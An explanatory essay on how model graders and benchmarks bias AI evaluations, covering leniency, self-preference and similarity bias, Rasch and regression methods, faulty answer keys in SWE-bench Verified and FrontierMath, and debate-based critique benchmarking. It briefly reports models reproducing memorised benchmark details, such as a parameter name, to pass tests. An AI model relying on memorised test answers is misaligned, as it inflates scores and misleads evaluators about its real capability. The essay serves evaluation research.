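*CyclicJudge* gives reason to doubt that an evaluator could measure each grader's leniency once and subtract it from then on, because leniency may change from one test to another. The same five models also graded one another on the chatbot test MT-Bench, with marks from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on that test, with an average mark of 9.0 compared with 8.2 for the panel, but on MindEval its average mark was below the panel's.

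A model's strictness as a grader didn't correspond to its capability. The panel ranked Gemini first on MT-Bench and GPT-5.2 a close second, but Gemini was the most generous grader and GPT-5.2 the strictest.

The effect on rankings also depended on the test. On MindEval, four of the five graders ranked the models in the same order. On MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on the grader, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which the panel placed last, gave itself the joint highest mark. The paper suggests that MindEval's specialized marking instructions may reduce the influence of style.

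### Graders that make the same mistakes as the candidate

Using a grader that isn't one of the candidates avoids self-preference, but the scores will still be biased if graders also favour other models that resemble them. Testing for this requires a measure of resemblance. How often two models give the same answer is a misleading measure, because two good models will often agree just by both being right.

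Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for this. They start with the agreement that two models would reach by chance if their mistakes were unrelated. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, the expected agreement is:

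$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, if they choose evenly among the wrong ones. The similarity measure is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that is possible:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

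The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance, averaged over the questions, that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its own probabilities. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models with their accuracies would, and values near 1 mean they make nearly all the same mistakes.

For example, suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and are fully certain of every answer. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. Suppose also that they both miss 10 of the same questions, so both are right on 70. If they always choose the same wrong option on those 10, they agree on 80 questions and their similarity is 0.42. If they always choose different wrong options, they agree on 70 and their similarity is 0.13. Error consistency, an older measure, is 0.375 in both cases because it counts only whether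 each model was right or wrong.

To test whether a model's similarity to its grader affects its grades, Goel and colleagues took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that make sense without their answer options. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine graders. The graders then marked the written answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

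One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all models, similarity to the grader had an average correlation of 0.84 with the grader's score. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate graders, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation then ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and was statistically significant for every grader. Larger graders' scores depended more on accuracy and less on similarity.

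This probably happens because a grader without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. The effect is a milder form of the reversed ranking described earlier, where the grader's own answers were used as the key.

Success with weak models can make a grader look more reliable than it is. Goel and colleagues compared nine graders' scores with those of a panel that could see the correct options. Llama-3.1-8B accepted too many wrong answers from every model. Qwen2.5-72B caught the weaker models' errors well, but became as lenient as Llama-3.1-8B as the models it graded improved.

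Suppose a grader would get 10 of 100 questions wrong. A weak model gets 50 wrong, and because its mistakes are scattered, only 2 of them match the grader's. A strong model gets 15 wrong, and 9 match. If the grader accepts every correct answer, plus any wrong answer it would have given itself, it passes 4% of the weak model's errors and 60% of the strong model's. The weak model then scores 52% when its true score is 50%, and the strong model scores 94% when its true score is 85%. An evaluator who had checked the grader only on the weak model would expect it to catch 96% of errors.

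These results are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar to a grader without harming the model's abilities, which nobody has yet found. Strong models also tend to fail on harder questions, where a grader would struggle to spot any error, whether or not it would make the same one. Under either explanation, the false-positive rate measured on an old model is a poor guide to the rate on a better one.

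The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they examined, and harder questions explained little of the trend. All of these models are now well behind the leaders, and the measure covers only multiple-choice answers, so we don't know whether the trend has continued. If it has, a panel of the best models from rival companies will be less independent than it looks. The paper also finds that a model trained on another's labels gains more when the two are dissimilar.

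### Rasch models

Subtracting averages is a crude method when scores are percentages. A lenient grader can add 20 points to a score of 50% but not to a score of 95%, so the same leniency produces different gaps at different levels. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, proposed a model in 1960 that avoids this problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

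$$\log \frac{P_{ni}}{1-P_{ni}} = \theta_n - \delta_i$$

Here P is the probability that person n succeeds on question i, θ is the person's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. If two people have abilities of 2 and 1, their log-odds differ by 1 on every question, because δ cancels. Rasch wanted a comparison between two people to come out the same whichever questions they had answered. This holds only if the data fit the equation. They don't fit if, for example, a question is easy for one model and hard for another of equal ability.

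The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, extends the idea to tests that need graders. It adds the grader as another influence on the mark:

$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - c_j - f_k$$

P with subscript k is the probability that grader j gives person n a mark of k on question i. The term c is the grader's severity, which is the opposite of leniency, and f is the difficulty of getting from mark k − 1 to mark k. When the grader only accepts or rejects an answer, there is a single step, so f can be set to zero.

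Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and 0 and answer a question of difficulty 0. A strict grader with a severity of 0.5 accepts the better model's answer with probability 62% and the other's with probability 38%. For a lenient grader with a severity of −0.5, the figures are 82% and 62%. The gap between the models is 24 percentage points with the strict grader and 20 with the lenient one, but the gap in log-odds is 1 with both.

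With this model, evaluators need enough overlap to link the graders, but not every grader has to mark every answer. For instance, graders 1 and 2 could share some answers, and graders 2 and 3 could share others. Without any links, as when three models each grade only their own answers, high scores could come from able models or lenient graders.

The basic many-facet model has no term for favouritism. If a grader favours one model, its marks will fit the equation badly, and the evaluator has to check the residuals for this or add an interaction term. Marks from a grader that compresses the gaps between models also fit badly, because the equation assumes that every grader separates good answers from bad ones equally well.

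### Generalizability theory

Rasch models estimate how severe each grader is. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing, instead estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the uncertainty of a score, and so tells an evaluator what to collect more of. *CyclicJudge* applies it to model graders. Suppose K graders, drawn from a panel of K_tot, mark m answers to each of n questions. The variance of one model's average score is then:

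$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

The four variances come from differences between questions, differences between repeated answers to one question, leftover noise, and differences between graders. Adding questions doesn't reduce the variance from differences between graders, because it is the only term without n.

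For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the paper's estimates for the four variances are 1.53, 0.27, 1.49 and 0.95. With 80 questions, one answer to each and one grader, the total variance is 0.99, of which the choice of grader contributes 0.95. The standard error is therefore about one mark out of ten. Doubling the number of questions barely changes it. Adding a second grader reduces it to about 0.6 marks, and using all five graders reduces it to about 0.16.

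That last figure assumes that the five graders are the only ones of interest. If they are a sample of the graders an evaluator might have used, variation between graders still contributes to the standard error when all five take part, making it about half a mark. The smaller figure is enough to predict how this panel would mark new questions, but judging whether a result would hold with other graders requires the larger one.

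The theory also distinguishes decisions about a model's level from decisions about its rank. If the models share their graders, leniency adds error to decisions about level but not to those about rank. *CyclicJudge* estimates the grader term for each model separately, which mixes leniency with favouritism, but its tables of average scores are enough to separate the two. Dividing up the variation in those tables gives the following shares, though the interaction share also includes some noise.

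| Source of variation | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the model | 43% | 63% |
| Leniency of the grader | 35% | 20% |
| Interaction | 22% | 17% |

On MT-Bench, an interaction of this size made a single grader's choice of winner unreliable. In each repeated sample, one randomly chosen grader marked all five models, and its top model differed from the whole panel's roughly half the time. Increasing the number of answers per question from 5 to 50 made no difference. Leniency can't explain the disagreement, because all five models had the same grader in each sample. The top three models were within 0.14 marks of each other, so a grader's slight preferences were enough to reorder them.

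The paper proposes rotating the graders so that each marks an equal share of every model's answers. This takes no more grading than using a single grader. The rotating graders chose a different winner from the full panel in 20% of samples with 5 answers per question, and in 0.2% with 50. Rotation averages out individual graders' preferences, but it only brings the results closer to the panel's overall judgement.

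### A regression that includes favouritism

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, put these parts into one regression. For grader j and model n, the underlying score is:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_j^{\text{grader}} + \beta_n^{\text{model}} + \beta_{jn}^{\text{grader} \times \text{model}}$$

The terms correspond to the grand mean, leniency, ability and residual in the three-by-three table, but φ is on a log-odds scale. Cut points turn φ into marks from 1 to 10. The regression estimates them from the data, so the steps from 5 to 6 and from 9 to 10 can differ in size. Without the last term, the regression is close to a many-facet Rasch model.

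The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a rough assumption about the likely size of each effect and updates it with the data to give a range of plausible values. An evaluator can fit the regression with and without the interaction term and check which version better predicts marks left out of the fit. If the interaction term doesn't improve the predictions, there is little evidence of favouritism.

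Graders can also be grouped, for example into humans and models. The regression then estimates an average leniency for each group and assumes that individual graders vary around it. This helps when some people have marked only a few answers, because the regression also uses data from the rest of the group to estimate their leniency.

Adding more terms to the regression can separate favouritism from other preferences. If a grader prefers model A's answers, and model A writes at length, the grader may be rating long answers higher whichever model wrote them. Including the difference in length as a term shows how much of the preference remains when the answers are equally long.

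The regression can also explain why graders disagree. In one example, Dubois and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. It was below zero, which would normally suggest that the graders were useless. Agreement rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's estimated leniency, because the graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be, and much less about which answers were better.

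All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how much favouritism real graders have. In the self-preference example, the plausible ranges for a grader's treatment of its own model and of its rival partly overlapped, and the researchers say a firm conclusion would need more data. Real evaluations may need many answers for each pair of grader and model to detect favouritism of a few points.

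### An error that every grader shares

All of these methods compare graders with one another, so none can detect an error that every grader makes. Suppose that in the first three-by-three table, model A solved 15 questions with a method that none of the graders understood, and all three rejected those answers. If they had understood the method, model A's scores would have been 83, 81 and 91, with an average of 85 instead of 70. Every residual and every difference in leniency between graders would have been the same, so the whole error goes into the estimate of ability.

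The more elaborate models treat such an error the same way. In a Rasch model it lowers θ, and the data may still fit the equation perfectly. In generalizability theory it becomes part of the panel's average, as *CyclicJudge* acknowledges, and in the Bayesian regression it becomes part of the candidate's effect. Adding graders with the same blind spot would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure. Campbell and Fiske's warning about agreement between similar methods applies here, especially when every grader is weaker than the candidate.

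The similarity measure can give some warning of shared errors, because graders that make the same mistakes on old questions may well do so on new ones. But it needs an answer key to calculate the models' accuracy, so it only works on questions with known answers.

Adding human graders helps if people can see what the models miss. Teja and colleagues could test their panel this way because most people can count the dogs in a picture. If people and models all reject a correct proof because they can't follow it, the regression will show that they are equally lenient and have no favourites.

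## Answer keys, tests and reference solutions as graders

An evaluator can often give a weak grader knowledge it lacks, which a panel can't do if none of its members has that knowledge. To mark the claim that 1,847 × 293 = 541,171 without help, a grader has to do the multiplication. If the evaluator supplies the right product, the grader only has to check whether two numbers match. This makes it stronger on the task, accepting more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones, without changing its general ability. It may even make fewer mistakes than the candidate model, which it must do to get past the factor-of-two limit on saving expert labels.

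Comparing an answer with a reference is easy when all correct answers look alike, as numbers do. It is harder for proofs, because a valid proof may use a different approach from the reference, and the grader then has to follow the mathematics. A grader that rejects whatever differs from the reference will penalize original solutions.

### Privileged information

Zhou and colleagues call this kind of help privileged information, because the grader has it and the candidate model doesn't. It can be a worked solution, guidelines for rating answers to a particular question, people's ratings of earlier answers, or, for questions about an image, a detailed caption. The evaluator writes it or has a model draft it, then adds it to the grader's instructions.

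On RewardBench, the grader has to pick the response that people preferred from each of 2,985 pairs. Rating guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%, and that of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 82.1% to 88.0%. The smaller model with guidelines did about as well as the larger one without them.

Zhou and colleagues measured how well each grader's preferences correlated with the average of five human raters on Vibe-Eval's 269 questions about images. Privileged information more than doubled the correlation, and both Gemini models exceeded the 0.55 that an individual human rater achieved. Reference answers helped most, adding over 0.20. Captions added at most 0.07 when there was no reference answer. However, a model wrote some of the guidelines from people's ratings of the same questions, which would inflate the result if those ratings were also used to test the grader.

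The hardest test used olympiad-level problems from the MathOdyssey benchmark. Human experts compared 136 pairs of responses, and five model graders compared the same pairs with and without the full solution. With the solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts rose the most, from 0.34 to 0.71, and GPT-4o's rose the least, by 0.18. But a simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, so much of Claude's improvement probably came from knowing that answer. The rest of the solution matters more when neither response is right and the grader has to compare partial progress.

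Claude was also one of the two candidates in every pair, so it was grading its own answers, and privileged information seems to do little to reduce a grader's preference for its own answers. On Vibe-Eval, the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading errors that fitted such a preference was 43% without privileged information and 45% with it. The share that fitted a preference for longer answers fell from 73% to 64%, and the share for formatted text fell from 20% to 9%.

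Zhou and colleagues also turned reference solutions into hints for the candidates, to get useful scores from problems that were otherwise too hard. On mathematics problems that both Gemini models had solved less than 10% of the time, hints raised accuracy from almost zero to over 80%. The hints changed the models' ranking. Without hints, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but with three hints it fell more than 30 points behind even Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o's result without hints may partly reflect the choice of problems, which the researchers picked because the Gemini models usually failed them. Still, a score with hints seems to measure both mathematical ability and the ability to use hints.

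### A weak grader with a good reference

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much grading depends on the quality of the reference. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Experts marked the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the rest with no reference, with a reference they had written, or with one a person had written or corrected.

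The table shows how well two of these graders agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's κ. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Grader | Reference | Questions the grader could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Human | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.52 | 0.13 |
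| GPT-4o | Human | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Qwen 2.5 7B, the weaker model, answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. But when Qwen had a human reference, it graded about as well as GPT-4o did with its own references on the questions each model could answer, and far better on the questions each could not. This comparison is rough because the two models could answer different sets of questions. GPT-4o's references didn't help with the questions it got wrong because they contained the same mistakes.

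When the task was to pick the correct response from a pair, GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.86 on the questions it could answer, while the smaller Qwen with human references scored 0.78 on those it could. On the questions they could not answer, GPT-4o scored 0.16 and Qwen scored 0.63. A capable grader can manage without outside help on questions it would get right, but an evaluator without an answer key doesn't know which questions those are.

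A reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders together reached a κ of 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's references, which people had confirmed as correct, and 0.46 without a reference. With human references that the researchers had falsified, κ fell to 0.21, mostly because the graders rejected correct answers. Graders occasionally detected that a reference was wrong and overrode it, but evaluators can't rely on this.

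Bad references are a practical problem too. GPT-4 wrote the references that come with MT-Bench, and when Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they planned to use, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

The study's experts could see the human references while marking. A wrong reference could have misled the expert and the model in the same way, and the study would have counted their shared error as agreement.

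### Rubrics

An essay has no single correct answer, so evaluators often give the grader a rubric, a description of what earns marks. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of using a rubric. They had five models grade student essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to get harmful answers out of a model, all of which experts had already graded.

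The simplest method, putting the whole rubric into one prompt, worked best. Compared with baseline model graders, it reduced the average distance from the experts' marks by 9 to 25 percentage points. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. Having a model refine the rubric, or using software to search for better instructions, often added noise or fitted the grader too closely to artificial practice data. Giving the grader a checklist may help with small models or tasks with many criteria, but it had no consistent advantage.

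In a small pilot, the single-rubric grader did as well as or sometimes better than non-expert people, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues still advise developers to check their graders against experts before using them. A rubric leaves more work to the grader than a worked solution does. If a rubric gives a mark for "a suitable control experiment", the grader has to know enough biology to tell whether the control is suitable.

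### What a wrong key does to a score

Answer keys and tests are themselves graders, and their strength depends on the people who wrote them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 open-ended questions, and 10 of its keys give wrong answers that no model would reach by working the problems out. A perfect model would then score 90%.

If the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on 10 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 95% must have matched at least five of the key's wrong answers, so its true score is at most 95%. It has learned the key's errors, most likely because the key was in its training data.

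Faulty keys have less effect on comparisons between less capable models. Two models with true scores of 80% and 70%, whose mistakes are unrelated to the faulty keys, would score 72% and 63%. Their order stays the same, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9. The order is more likely to change if the key's author made a common mistake, such as forgetting a special case, because models that make the same mistake gain marks.

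Faulty keys also account for a growing share of failures as models improve. A model with a true score of 50% would fail 55 of the 100 questions on average, and 10 of those (18%) would have wrong keys. A model with a true score of 95% would fail about 14.5, and the same 10 would make up 69% of them. Most of the questions the stronger model fails would therefore have wrong keys, even though 90% of the benchmark's keys are right.

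### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The candidate model gets the project's code and a description of a fault, which it has to repair. Hidden tests check that the repair works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and filtering out the flawed ones.

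OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

That percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected the 138 for being hard to pass, and unfair tests are one reason they might be. The rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4%, which is what it would be if none of the other problems had a serious fault. The selection was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy, because a test that accepts broken repairs would rarely appear among the problems that a model keeps failing.

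In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one problem is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. A correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests covered features missing from the description. One of these problems came from a repair of three separate faults in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three although the description includes only one.

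GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not call for. The model's reasoning included a recollection that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. This resembles the model that scores 95% in the example, although knowing a project's history is also useful in real programming. OpenAI found that models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some problems or solutions. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

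OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The website NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, again including overly strict tests.

### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization. The problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve, and a program checks the final answer. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in twenty.

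The error rate turned out to be much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a second version on June 12. The changelog on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) page lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all the tiers, or 42% of the original 350. Unlike OpenAI's figure for SWE-bench Verified, this percentage describes the whole benchmark.

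The earlier estimate came from a sample of an early version, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The reviewers also had stronger models to work with. In 2024 no leading model could solve more than 2% of the problems, while by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was solving 87% of the corrected problems in the first three tiers. Models that can solve a problem are probably much better at finding mistakes in its answer key.

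According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models similar. This is roughly what would happen if the models had rarely reproduced the wrong answers. The old scores would have misled people about how close AI was to mastering these problems, but mostly not about which model was ahead.

An evaluator can repair some faults without running the models again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page describes two faults from January 2026. One was in the grader, so Epoch only had to re-grade the stored answers, and it found that GPT-5 Pro and four set-ups of GPT-5.2 had been right. The other was in the problem statement, so the models had answered the wrong question and Epoch had to give the corrected one to every model that had scored over 10% on that tier.

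### Who can write the reference

A good reference needs a capable writer. The finance questions took about an hour each to write and check, and FrontierMath needed more than 60 mathematicians. Zhou and colleagues warn that human-written references may be too expensive for large, difficult benchmarks, and that relying entirely on model-written ones could amplify the models' errors.

As a cheaper option, Krumdick and colleagues recommend having a model write the reference and a person verify it. Their results suggest this works almost as well, although using a model's own references increases its bias towards its own answers. The person must still be able to recognize a wrong solution, and the experts who first reviewed FrontierMath evidently missed many.

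For a few tasks, an evaluator can have the correct answer without being able to solve the problem. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a model for the factors. An evaluator can grade a forecast by waiting for the outcome. But nobody has a reference proof for an open problem, or a reference treatment plan better than any doctor could write.

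## Grading by checking one claimed error at a time

Showing that a proof is wrong doesn't require a reference proof. Suppose a fifty-page argument depends on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim is true for every n from 0 to 39, so a careful reader might accept it. But when n is 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that the argument fails, without understanding the rest of it.

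Examples like this suggest that a weak grader can measure a strong model as long as checking is easier than solving. If so, an evaluator could also exceed the factor-of-two limit on saving expert labels, because that limit assumes grading is about as hard as the task.

To certify that a whole answer is correct, a grader has to be satisfied with every step, which may be nearly as hard as writing the answer. The grader only has to look at one step when ruling on a claimed error, but someone else must already have found the error.

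### The gap between checking and solving

There is some evidence that models are better at judging whole answers than at producing them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Models that solved 60–74% of the tasks were right 76–91% of the time when judging whether a proposed answer was correct. The same models wrote the proposed answers, so approving every answer would have been right about 60–74% of the time. The models did better than that, so they were doing some real checking.

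The gap varies by task, as GPT 5's poor marking of flawed solutions showed, and it can be too small to help. Even a checker that is right 91% of the time is a poor grader for a candidate that is right 95% of the time.

Judging a single claimed error should be easier than either job. An evaluation built on these judgments needs a source of claims, and other strong models are the obvious candidates.

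### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose an evaluation of this kind for what they call the post-comprehension regime. In that situation, people can no longer write hard enough questions, supply trusted answers, judge whole solutions or say how difficult a question is. Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, works as follows:

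1. One model, the setter, writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for errors in the setter's answer and faults in the question. If the adjudicators uphold a single objection, the evaluator drops the question.
3. Another model, the answerer, attempts the question. If it fails to answer, the setter wins.
4. The setter either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or alleges a specific error and gives evidence for it.
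5. The two models debate the alleged error, and the adjudicators rule on that claim alone. The setter wins if they uphold it, and the answerer wins if they reject it.

Requiring the setter to answer its own question discourages impossible or meaningless questions. The setter may also object that an answer is too obscure to check, for instance because it does not justify a major step. Without this rule, an answerer could win by writing proofs that nobody could follow.

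The evidence for an alleged error is called a witness. It might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines of the answer. Marro and colleagues describe the adjudicator, or verifier, as a procedure with a limited budget of time and effort:

$$\text{Check}_V(w;\, q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}$$

Here w is the witness, q the question, a the answer and B the budget. The verifier must be sound, meaning it never upholds an invalid witness. An answer is **critique-resilient** against a set of critics C, under verifier V and budget B, if the critics produce no valid claim that it is incorrect or obscure.

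If the verifier is sound, an upheld claim of incorrectness proves that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that the critics didn't find and prove an error, not that the answer is correct. Marro and colleagues state that their notion of correctness is relative to the critics, the verifier and the budget, and that stronger critics or a more capable verifier might expose errors that weaker ones miss. By definition, then, the measured capability depends on the grader.

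To turn wins and losses into a ranking, Marro and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. The probability that answerer b wins on the i-th question written by setter a is:

$$P(\text{answerer wins}) = \sigma(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

β is the answerer's strength, α is the setter's strength, and δ is how much harder or easier this question is than the setter's others. If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0, the answerer wins 73% of the time. Against a setter with an α of 2, it wins 50% of the time. This is the same form as the Rasch model, with the difficulty of a question split between its author and the question itself.

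The formula has no separate term for skill at finding errors. Marro and colleagues considered including one but dropped the idea, because an answer can survive either when the question was easy or when the critic missed a real mistake, and the outcome doesn't show which happened. A high α therefore reflects some mix of hard questions and skilled critics.

### Eight models and 44 areas of mathematics

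The experiment used four models near the frontier at the time (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale) and four weaker ones (Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5). Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all, and 271 of these survived the initial objections. Seven models attempted each surviving question, which gave 1,897 outcomes.

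The six models not involved in a dispute judged the disputed claim. If they all agreed, their verdict stood. Otherwise, a person decided. The adjudicators had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. They spent about 90 hours on 186 claims (roughly half an hour each), including some from preliminary work.

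As expected, the four frontier models ranked above the four weaker ones. The formula, fitted to some of the questions, correctly predicted 92% of outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions.

Those correlations are high partly because the models fall into two widely separated groups. On all three competitions, each frontier model scored above 80% and each weaker model scored below 30%. A ranking that put the two groups in the right order but arranged the models at random within each group would have an average correlation of 0.76. The results show that the method can tell GPT-5.2 from GPT-4o, but they give much less evidence that it can tell GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5.

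### Weak adjudicators and the outcomes they could change

Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, including weak ones, and recalculated the ranking of answerers. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 to 1. On their project page, they conclude informally that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

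Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight models gives a correlation of 0.976, so every substitute adjudicator either reproduced the original ranking or swapped one pair of neighbours. GPT-3.5 reproduced it exactly, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek each swapped a pair. This suggests that the correlation does not measure skill at adjudication.

The explanation is probably that adjudicators decided very few of the outcomes. The table is based on the counts in the paper's appendix.

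| How the game ended | Outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answerer gave no answer | 78 | 4% |
| The setter accepted the answer | 1,201 | 63% |
| The model judges unanimously upheld the alleged error | 566 | 30% |
| The model judges unanimously rejected it | 10 | 0.5% |
| The judges disagreed and a person decided | 44 | 2% |

(The counts add up to 1,899, two more than the stated total, which makes no difference to the argument.)

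Only about a third of outcomes involved any adjudication, and only 2% (44 cases) needed a person. Deciding those 44 cases by coin toss would have changed about 22 of them, or roughly three of each answerer's 237 or so outcomes. People also ruled on 17 objections to the setters' questions and answers. Each ruling could have added or removed seven outcomes, but together these make up only about 6% of the total. A correlation close to 1 was therefore likely regardless of what replaced the human adjudicators.

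Even a substitute that ruled on every dispute would have had little influence. The setters alleged 618 errors, and the final wins and losses imply that the adjudicators upheld about 593 of them (96%). An adjudicator that upheld every claim without reading it would have changed only about 25 outcomes. It would have resembled the earlier grader, which had a high agreement rate because it accepted every answer.

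The experiment gives some support for using weak adjudicators. Every panel of six included at least two of the four weaker models, and the panels were unanimous on 93% of alleged errors. But the judges may not have needed much mathematics, because they could often reach the correct verdict just by noticing a concession. They saw the debate as well as the claim, and were instructed to treat the setter as right if the answerer conceded or fixed the problem.

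GPT-3.5 sometimes failed even at checking a single claimed error. In one example from the paper, an answer confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm and the trace norm. The setter pointed this out and the answerer conceded. Five judges ruled for the setter, but GPT-3.5 ruled for the answerer even though it wrote in its explanation that the criticism was valid.

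In a harder test, about half of the critics' claims would be false, the critics would argue well, and the defenders would never concede. GPT-3.5 might still do well, but these results don't show that it would.

### Who looked for the errors

In the 1,201 games where the setter accepted the answer, the setter was the only critic. The definition of critique-resilience allows for a set of critics, and the setter's own answer must withstand critiques from all the other models, but only the setter critiques the answerer's work. If the setter missed an error, the answerer won and no adjudicator saw the answer.

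The critics in this experiment were often as capable as the best answerers. Four models, probably the four frontier models, had all 44 of their questions admitted, while one model had only 8 admitted. Those four supplied about 65% of the questions and the same share of the criticism. The experiment replaced the person who rules on a claim with a weaker model but kept the strong models that made the claims. Recalculating the ranking using only questions and critiques from the four weaker models would test weak-to-strong evaluation more directly.

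One way Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors was to treat the judgments of GPT-5.4, a newer model, as the truth. GPT-5.4 agreed with each model's critiques 88–96% of the time. The share of answers it judged correct ranged from 16% to 99% across models, so even models that were poor at mathematics seemed to be good at critiquing it. But this check can't reveal an error that GPT-5.4 also missed.

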